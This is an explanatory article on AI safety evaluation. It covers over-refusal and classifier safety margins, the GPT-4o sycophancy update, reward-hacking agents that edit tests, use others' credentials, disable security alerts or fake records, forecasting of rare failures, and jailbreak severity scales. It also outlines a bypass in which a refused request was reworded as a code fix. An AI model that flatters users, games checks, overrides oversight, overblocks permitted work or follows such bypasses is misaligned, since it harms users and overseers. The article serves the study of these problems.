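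Under this approach, testers have to count failures differently. Röttger and colleagues treated an answer that offered only alternatives as a full refusal, but the same answer can earn three points out of four on OpenAI's scale. A bare refusal gets one point, even if the request was malicious. An answer to an innocent question can also fail by giving too much dangerous detail.

Over-refusal also becomes harder to detect. A licensed pyrotechnician who needs exact figures and gets a polite checklist still can't do the job, but a search for phrases like "I can't help with that" may miss the problem. Other researchers prefer to keep the refusal and make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers it towards explaining its refusals and offering alternatives.

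### The safety margin

Some over-refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its hacking classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If the classifiers blocked only clearly harmful requests, small errors of judgement would let dangerous ones through. With the margin, a request has to look very clearly safe before Fable will answer it.

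Anthropic blocks some harmless coding tasks as a precaution. This margin makes some jailbreaks less serious, because a trick that only slightly misleads the classifier may unlock just one of those harmless tasks.

Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This was a change from 2025, when Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the aim for an earlier Claude was "to really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Fable 5 launched with almost every biology query blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defends this by arguing that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

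In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about their lab results or symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new hacking safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Allowing requests that were previously blocked reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

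### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a lab receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.005 × 999,900).

More generally, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

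*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here, 95 of roughly 5,095 blocks are correct, or 1.9%. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

Now suppose the lab widens its safety margin, so that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also blocks 2% of harmless ones.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
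| Narrow margin | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Wide margin | 99 | About 20,000 | 0.5% |

The wider margin stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones, or 3,750 for each additional harmful request. That may be justified if the four requests could help someone start an epidemic, but it clearly isn't if they would produce insults.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. If nearly all of the 5,000 come from 10,000 requests by security engineers, those engineers have nearly half of their requests refused, while the average stays at 0.5%. Tech Jacks Solutions makes this objection to Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because an average doesn't show how often users in a particular field are affected, a lab should publish separate rates for security, medicine and biology.

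### Complaints from security professionals

Security professionals are among the most affected, because defending a system often involves attacking it. Anthropic acknowledges that the penetration testing and exploit writing that Fable 5 blocks are part of their daily work. Users also complained that the classifiers reacted to the topic of a request alone. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites one bug report about a refusal to edit a security architect's résumé and another about a refusal after the user typed only "hello!". These reports are anecdotes and don't show how often such mistakes happened.

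Anthropic replies that an authorised tester and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing. A classifier can't reliably determine from the text who is asking or whether they have permission. Better training can stop it from reacting to "hello!", but won't stop it from confusing the tester with the criminal. The company therefore intends to block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

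By September it had programmes that gave vetted professionals looser safeguards, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. Other customers could use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them.

The argument for blocking is weaker when attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify every vulnerability in the report that had led to Fable 5's suspension in June. It still trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The classifier gave the public little extra protection, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often.

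At first, Fable 5 also did not tell users when its safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models intervened. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (frb) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, because users can't probe them. But users can't report a mistake they don't know about, so outsiders had no way to check that claim. Anthropic made these interventions visible within days of the launch. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows scientific progress.

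### Is over-refusal the lesser failure?

Röttger and colleagues doubt that over-refusal is as serious as unsafe compliance. They point out that a needless refusal makes a model less helpful but doesn't obviously cause harm, so it may be reasonable to accept some needless refusals if that makes the model much safer. A refused user can often rephrase the question, search the web or try another model, but nobody can undo a successful attack with a pathogen.

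This argument is good for requests about a joke or a video game, but weaker when someone needs to answer a hospital's questions about a relative's overdose, because a delay could be as harmful as a bad answer. A refusal can also leave a vulnerability unpatched or send a user to a model that makes up an answer. Each refusal may do little damage, but the harm from thousands of them can add up, especially in a small profession whose members keep getting the same refusal.

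A fair comparison therefore depends on what the blocked request could lead to. The wide margin is easiest to defend for requests about making pathogens more dangerous, where even one success could kill many people and a verified researcher could get access another way. It is much harder to defend for requests like help reading a blood test. Anthropic's August update suggests that many of Fable 5's original biology blocks were on requests like this, and that the company could remove them with about two months' work.

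It is unclear how much that update reduced safety, if at all. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it published the 85% reduction without saying how many harmful biology requests the old and new versions missed. If the new version misses no more than the old one, the wider margin mainly let Anthropic release earlier, but if it misses noticeably more, the margin that caused those frustrating refusals was also blocking some harmful requests.

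## Which harmful outputs appear when nobody is attacking?

A model can also give a harmful answer to a harmless request, and the user may not notice that anything is wrong. It might praise a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medication, mishandle a conversation with someone who is suicidal, or confidently state the wrong dose of a drug. An agent might cheat to finish a job, for example by deleting the checks that its program keeps failing.

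A tester looking for jailbreaks can work backwards from what the attacker wants, but without an attacker, the tester has to guess which ordinary situation will cause the failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts inside the company. A user had told it not to send Slack messages, an instruction few testers would have thought dangerous, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications.

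### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval instead of giving good answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring responses to look preferable without improving them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model unusually sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains how the update got through review.

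OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases.

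OpenAI checked the model in several ways. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to get a sense of how it behaved. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those to the old one. These users seemed to like the new version.

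None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but mostly to follow overall progress, not to block a launch.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which did not come up explicitly. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

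The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people tend to like sycophantic models, and a test of their approval can easily count the failure as an improvement. The new reward signal had relied on the same kind of approval, so the test partly repeated the measurement that had helped cause the problem.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions.

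### What single questions and refusal rates miss

Sycophancy is much more common on some subjects than on others. An Anthropic analysis of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. A lab that tested mainly other subjects could therefore conclude that its model was hardly sycophantic.

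In *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor only means that it scored better on tests somebody built. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Refusal rates often fail to measure this. Ryan reports that a model that refused every question about suicide and self-harm could score very well without ever directing anyone to human help. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic likewise asks researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme to count both harm and over-refusal as failures, to state exactly what passes and what fails, and to cite the evidence for it.

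The paper's other main criticism is of single-prompt tests, because a model may respond well to the first message and badly by the fifth. Anthropic therefore recommends having another model play the user and react to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently every time. According to Business Standard, the model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule is sensible when the user is in crisis, because four good answers don't make up for a fifth that encourages self-harm. But it also makes longer tests harder to pass. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, about 10% of ten-reply conversations will fail. Labs can therefore compare their results only if the conversations are equally long.

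Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models show how much results can depend on whether testers use single prompts or conversations, although these tests used attackers rather than ordinary users. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attack success rates for the two methods differed by at least 15 percentage points in more than half of the models. Anthropic's models did best on single prompts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but best in conversations.

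A simulated user has to be believable, but language models tend to write long, tidy messages. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a simulator that writes briefly, reveals its situation gradually and makes typing mistakes. Before each message, it makes a short plan based on the last answer and the next point the scenario is supposed to reach. The simulator is the same for every model, and five experts rated its realism without knowing which model it was talking to.

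Other simulators are meant to be difficult but not hostile. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) requires its simulator to keep the user's original goal and forbids it from planting instructions or making malicious requests. Any agent failures therefore involve users who have ordinary requests but are hard to deal with, as many customers are.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, tested how 11 chatbots respond to users who bring them a grievance. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation says in an interview for The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that earlier work on extremism had focused on practical help, such as help planning an attack. Her team wanted to know how chatbots affect a person whose motivation to cause harm is still developing. A chatbot that refuses every request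 for bomb-making instructions could still do badly on this test by agreeing with everything the person says about their enemies.

### Models that look for failures in other models

Writing test scenarios by hand is slow, and people tend to test what they already worry about. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, an auditor model writes the scenarios and plays them out, and a judge model grades the transcripts. Anthropic released Bloom, another open-source framework, in December 2025 and published results for sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and bias in favour of the model itself.

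People still have to choose which behaviours to test. Bloom's four did not include medical safety, and *Three Behavioral Evals on Claude's Medical Safety* describes an outsider's attempt to fill that gap with tests of the same structure. In one test, Claude's instructions contained invented medical claims, such as fake warnings from the US drug regulator, and Claude did not defer to them. However, its disclaimers weakened as conversations went on.

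OpenAI gives its auditors more freedom. They have a lot of computing power, and they can change the task and its surroundings and adapt each attempt to how the model responded to the last one. According to OpenAI, the auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, and trying to get out of their restricted environment to recover lost data. Some models made up replacement records without telling the user. When the auditors find something that OpenAI's regular tests miss, the company confirms it and builds a fixed test that it can use to compare models and try out remedies.

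The judge can be the least reliable part of such a system. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's November paper warns that model judges may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or favour models from their own developer. They may also pass an answer because it contains a warning before the harmful part. A judge could likewise pass a sycophantic answer that praises the decision to stop the medication and adds "but you may want to talk to a doctor". Anthropic recommends checking judges against human experts. *CompanionSafe* requires the judge to quote the unsafe passages and give the turns in which they occur, so a person can check a verdict without rereading the whole conversation.

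### Agents that cheat on ordinary tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, an agent asked to repair a program until it passes all its tests may fail to find the fault and edit the tests instead. The program then passes, and the user installs it believing that it works. The US standards agency NIST traces reward hacking to reinforcement learning, where developers have to design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

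*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used three methods to catch agents cheating on programming problems. The agents could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers straight into the program. The researchers looked for edited files, ran tests the agents had not seen, and had a language model judge the work. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

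Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. The table combines Gray Swan's results with others reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
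| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But the developer's name alone is a poor guide, since two of Google's models are nearly 55 points apart. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI labs, but says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full control over what it publishes (Gray Swan, 2026).

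As with jailbreaks, an average can hide a serious weakness. If Opus 5.5 cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, it would score about 4%, but a user with that kind of task would always get a fake result.

The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby data. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. These models are older than Gray Swan's, but the much higher rates at the bottom of Gray Swan's table don't show that agents have become less honest, because Gray Swan's scenarios may be more likely to elicit cheating.

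### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Half of all runs is easy to detect. A failure that happens once in tens of thousands of uses is not, and it may still hurt many people. Suppose an assistant that summarises doctors' letters gives a dangerously wrong dose once in every 50,000 summaries. If the lab tests it on 5,000 letters, the chance of seeing no such mistake is

(1 − 1/50,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

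Nine times out of ten, the test will find no wrong doses. If people then use the assistant for 10 million summaries a day, about 200 of them will contain a wrong dose. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once before release, the lab would need to test about 150,000 summaries and have someone check the doses in all of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. A pass or fail doesn't show how likely a question is to produce a harmful answer. Two questions may both get safe answers, although one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. The researchers call this probability the question's elicitation probability. A lab can estimate it by asking the same question many times or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities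 the model assigns to each word.

The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. Let *Q(n)* be the level that only the riskiest one in *n* questions reaches. Then, for large *n*,

−log₁₀ *Q(n)* ≈ *C* / *nᵏ*

where *C* and *k* are constants that the lab estimates from the ten riskiest questions in its test. With made-up values of *C* = 32 and *k* = 0.3, the formula gives roughly the following.

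| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A lab that had tested 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answers. It would learn from the forecast that a set of 100,000 questions is likely to include one that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake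 because it makes a model look safer than it is.

In another experiment, which involved no attacker, researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that made a model an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used a small test to predict how likely the model was to choose the bad option under the worst set of instructions. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice, the forecasts were off by 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18.

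These predictions are useful, but they extend at most about a thousandfold beyond the test, and a popular chatbot answers billions of questions. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act freely. And the method assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test, so the forecast doesn't cover new kinds of requests or new settings.

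### Are invented scenarios too unrealistic?

Many researchers doubt that results from artificial tests apply elsewhere. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure the results are informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex, because each added part is another source of variation.

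With an invented scenario and enough computing power, an auditor may find a failure that no customer would encounter, as Jones and colleagues point out about searches that optimise for bad behaviour. The auditor may also miss a failure because the model recognises the test and behaves differently. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist objected to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 on these grounds, asking whether the company wouldn't have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive.

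OpenAI has compared its tests with real use, and the results partly answer this objection. Models that respected warnings more in a test also tended to do so in production, so the test was useful for ranking them. But models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since it means the test exaggerated the problem for these models, while sceptics usually fear the opposite. Agents also go wrong outside tests, as the one that disabled OpenAI's security alerts did.

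Labs can make scenarios more realistic by basing them on real events. Anthropic bases some of its scenarios on internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI goes further and replays real ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. If the conversation involved an agent working on code, another language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded results. A new model can then take different actions from the original model without touching a real system.

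Replaying real conversations gives a better idea of how often a failure occurs among users, and it can turn up situations nobody would have invented. It is weaker on rare failures, which may not be in the sample, and on new products, which have no traffic to replay. The simulated tools sometimes give inconsistent responses that reveal the test to the model. Outside researchers can't easily repeat these tests because users' conversations are private.

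This method would have suited the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could have had the old and new versions continue the same few thousand conversations about relationships, health and money, and counted how often each endorsed a bad decision. With enough conversations, even a moderate increase would have stood out, whatever users in the A/B test thought of the new version. But the graders would have had to look for sycophancy, which was not part of the release process in April 2025.

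## How serious is a given jailbreak?

A lab that learns of several jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first, and whether any is serious enough to restrict access to the model. AI companies had no agreed way to decide this in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a bypass of Fable 5 and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### The Fable 5 suspension

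Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. Two days later, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy reportedly told senior officials that his company's researchers had prompted the model into giving restricted information about cyberattacks. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, which draws on Politico and Fortune, adds that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

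On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. Tom's Hardware reports that the order included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to The Record, this was the first known use of export controls to withdraw AI software, rather than chips or other hardware, from the public.

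According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration called the bypass a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". CNAS also reports that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would remedy "the safety issue" so Fable could return (Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*).

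Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It therefore classed the bypass as minor, meaning that it unlocked only probably harmless requests within Fable's safety margin, rather than as a narrow harmful jailbreak, which would have unlocked a specific dangerous behaviour.

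Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and didn't consider the technique a bypass. In the passage that Willison quotes, she describes how the researchers reworded a refused request as a request to fix code, then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes. She argues that defenders do this every day and that a model that couldn't help with it would be worse at fixing bugs. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agrees that the bypass was minor at most but concedes that it knows very little about the specifics.

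Most of the reassuring evidence therefore comes from Anthropic or from an expert it had asked for help. The comparison with weaker models shows that they could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but the same technique might have found harder ones in other code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe testing the technique on vulnerabilities that the weaker models had missed.

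Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. In a statement quoted by GovConWire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say how serious the bypass had been.

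The UK AI Security Institute, like Amazon, succeeded in attacking Fable. It developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, which CNAS cites. Yet at the end of June Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. These statements can both be true if the institute's technique worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. A government official who hears only that someone has jailbroken Fable can't tell whether the jailbreak is universal or whether it works on longer agent tasks.

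### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, and published it in early July. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
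|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
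| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. A jailbreak that needs an expert prompter could still give an experienced hacker a lot of help. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can pick out the three real ones, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise.

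Call the four scores *G*, *B*, *W* and *D*, in the order of the table. If *G* = 0, the jailbreak is at level 0, "informational", and the grader stops. Otherwise the total determines a provisional level:

level = band(*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*)

The levels above 0 are low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is level 4. A harmless demonstration of a common database attack, from ordinary tutorials, is level 0.

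Anthropic's rule gives a jailbreak a score of zero if it adds nothing to attackers' capabilities, because ease of use doesn't make such a jailbreak dangerous. A scale that only adds points can still give it a high score. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a company that pays bounties for jailbreaks, gives 40% of the weight to how many models and vendors a technique affects, 30% to its flexibility across subjects and 30% to how dangerous the output is. A technique that worked on every model and subject but produced nothing dangerous could therefore score 7 out of 10.

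Once a jailbreak provides some capability gain, however, Anthropic's scale also adds up the scores from each axis. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other three axes, for a total of 7. Another scores 4 for capability gain but 0 on the other axes, because it exposes a single vulnerability, takes great skill to use and is still secret. Its total is only 4, although it could help an expert attacker far more than the first.

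Anthropic therefore treats the calculated level as a floor. Graders may raise it if it underestimates the danger, which can happen when a particular output is dangerous enough to need a response, when nobody can fix the weakness soon, or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other known ones. They may not lower it, so they can't explain away an inconveniently high total.

### The same answer in 2021 and today

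Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate why timing matters. Log4Shell was a flaw in a logging component used by a vast number of programs, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In the example, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model, which then finds the flaw.

If this jailbreak had happened in December 2021, before any other tool or model could find Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been very large. A technique that worked only on that flaw would still have scored zero for breadth, which might have lowered the total. But one of Anthropic's reasons for raising the level is an unknown, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, so graders could have rated the jailbreak critical.

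Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so an attacker no longer needs a model to find it. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw, the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated level 0, even though the model has done the same thing it would have done before scanners could detect the flaw.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it decides what Fable's classifiers should block. It wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If many of those models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic would rather let Fable find and fix it too. Anthropic's tests imply that Amazon's bypass would also be at level 0, because every reported result was available elsewhere.

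### A second version from the industry

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's earlier scale "strikingly similar" but found no confirmation that Anthropic had shaped the new one. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

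The forum also uses four axes and a baseline that moves as public tools improve, but scores each axis from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. Some of its definitions are more specific. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if it restores roughly the hacking ability the model would have without safeguards. To get 3 for scope, it must work without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

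Capability gain also has more influence on the result, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. That should make it less likely that a broad, easy but nearly useless jailbreak outranks one that gives experts a real advantage. The forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it under its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

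### When other models set the baseline

Both scales let a lab's score improve because its competitors have become less safe. If a jailbreak gets Fable to write working exploits that no public model can match, it will be rated less serious once a public model can match them. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Mythos. On another of Anthropic's benchmarks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other popular open models never succeeded. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests.

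The capability gain from the Fable jailbreak would therefore have shrunk without any improvement in Fable. Anthropic ran these tests on a competitor's product, but it cites a CAISI report that reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3's ability.

The problem gets worse if the same technique jailbreaks two equally capable models. Each lab could count the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, score its own jailbreak zero, and leave it unfixed. Attackers could then get dangerous help from both models.

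In an emergency, though, it makes sense to ask what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Suspending a model cuts off every legitimate user but doesn't stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere. If Anthropic is right about Amazon's bypass, the June suspension had this effect. But the alternative may be less convenient for attackers. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's scale can count a jailbreak as severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires. Running GLM-5.3 without safeguards at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power, so a jailbroken model on a company's own servers could still help attackers who lack the hardware.

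The scale still fails in the case of the two labs. A simple remedy would be to exclude from the baseline every model that the technique breaks. Labs also need a minimum standard that doesn't depend on their competitors. FAR.AI published one alongside its leaderboard, in the form of a list of attacks that it says any frontier model should withstand (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). A developer whose model falls short of that standard should fix it even if an attacker could get the same help from another developer's model.

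### Labs that grade themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. They also say that labs use such different criteria that one company may hardly notice a jailbreak another would put in its top category. The floor rule doesn't help much, because it stops a lab from lowering the level after adding up the scores, but the lab chooses the scores itself, and a zero for capability gain is enough to determine the level.

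A published scale does make that choice easier to challenge. If a lab says public tools can match a jailbroken model, an outside expert can ask which tools it used and repeat the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale, but they want independent experts to hear appeals. If a lab overruled an expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. They would eventually like a third party to do the grading.

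Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a similar case and suggests that OWASP, a software security organisation, could host the scale. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project for AI vulnerabilities. CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak, test variations on models from across the industry and then assess the severity. Government graders wouldn't share a lab's commercial interest, but the June directive shows that officials may act while a jailbreak's severity is still in dispute.

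### What the scale leaves out

Anthropic's scale and the forum's both cover only hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to extend the work to other catastrophic risks, but the labs couldn't reuse the same axes unchanged. A jailbreak that exposes one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth because an attacker usually needs more than that, but in biology, help with a single pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. Breadth in biology might have to mean how many of the necessary steps the technique covers, rather than how many pathogens it works on.

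Capability gain is also harder to measure in biology, where testers can't quickly check whether an answer works. 0DIN scores answers about biological weapons by looking for expected technical details. This shows whether an answer is specific, but a specific answer can still be wrong.

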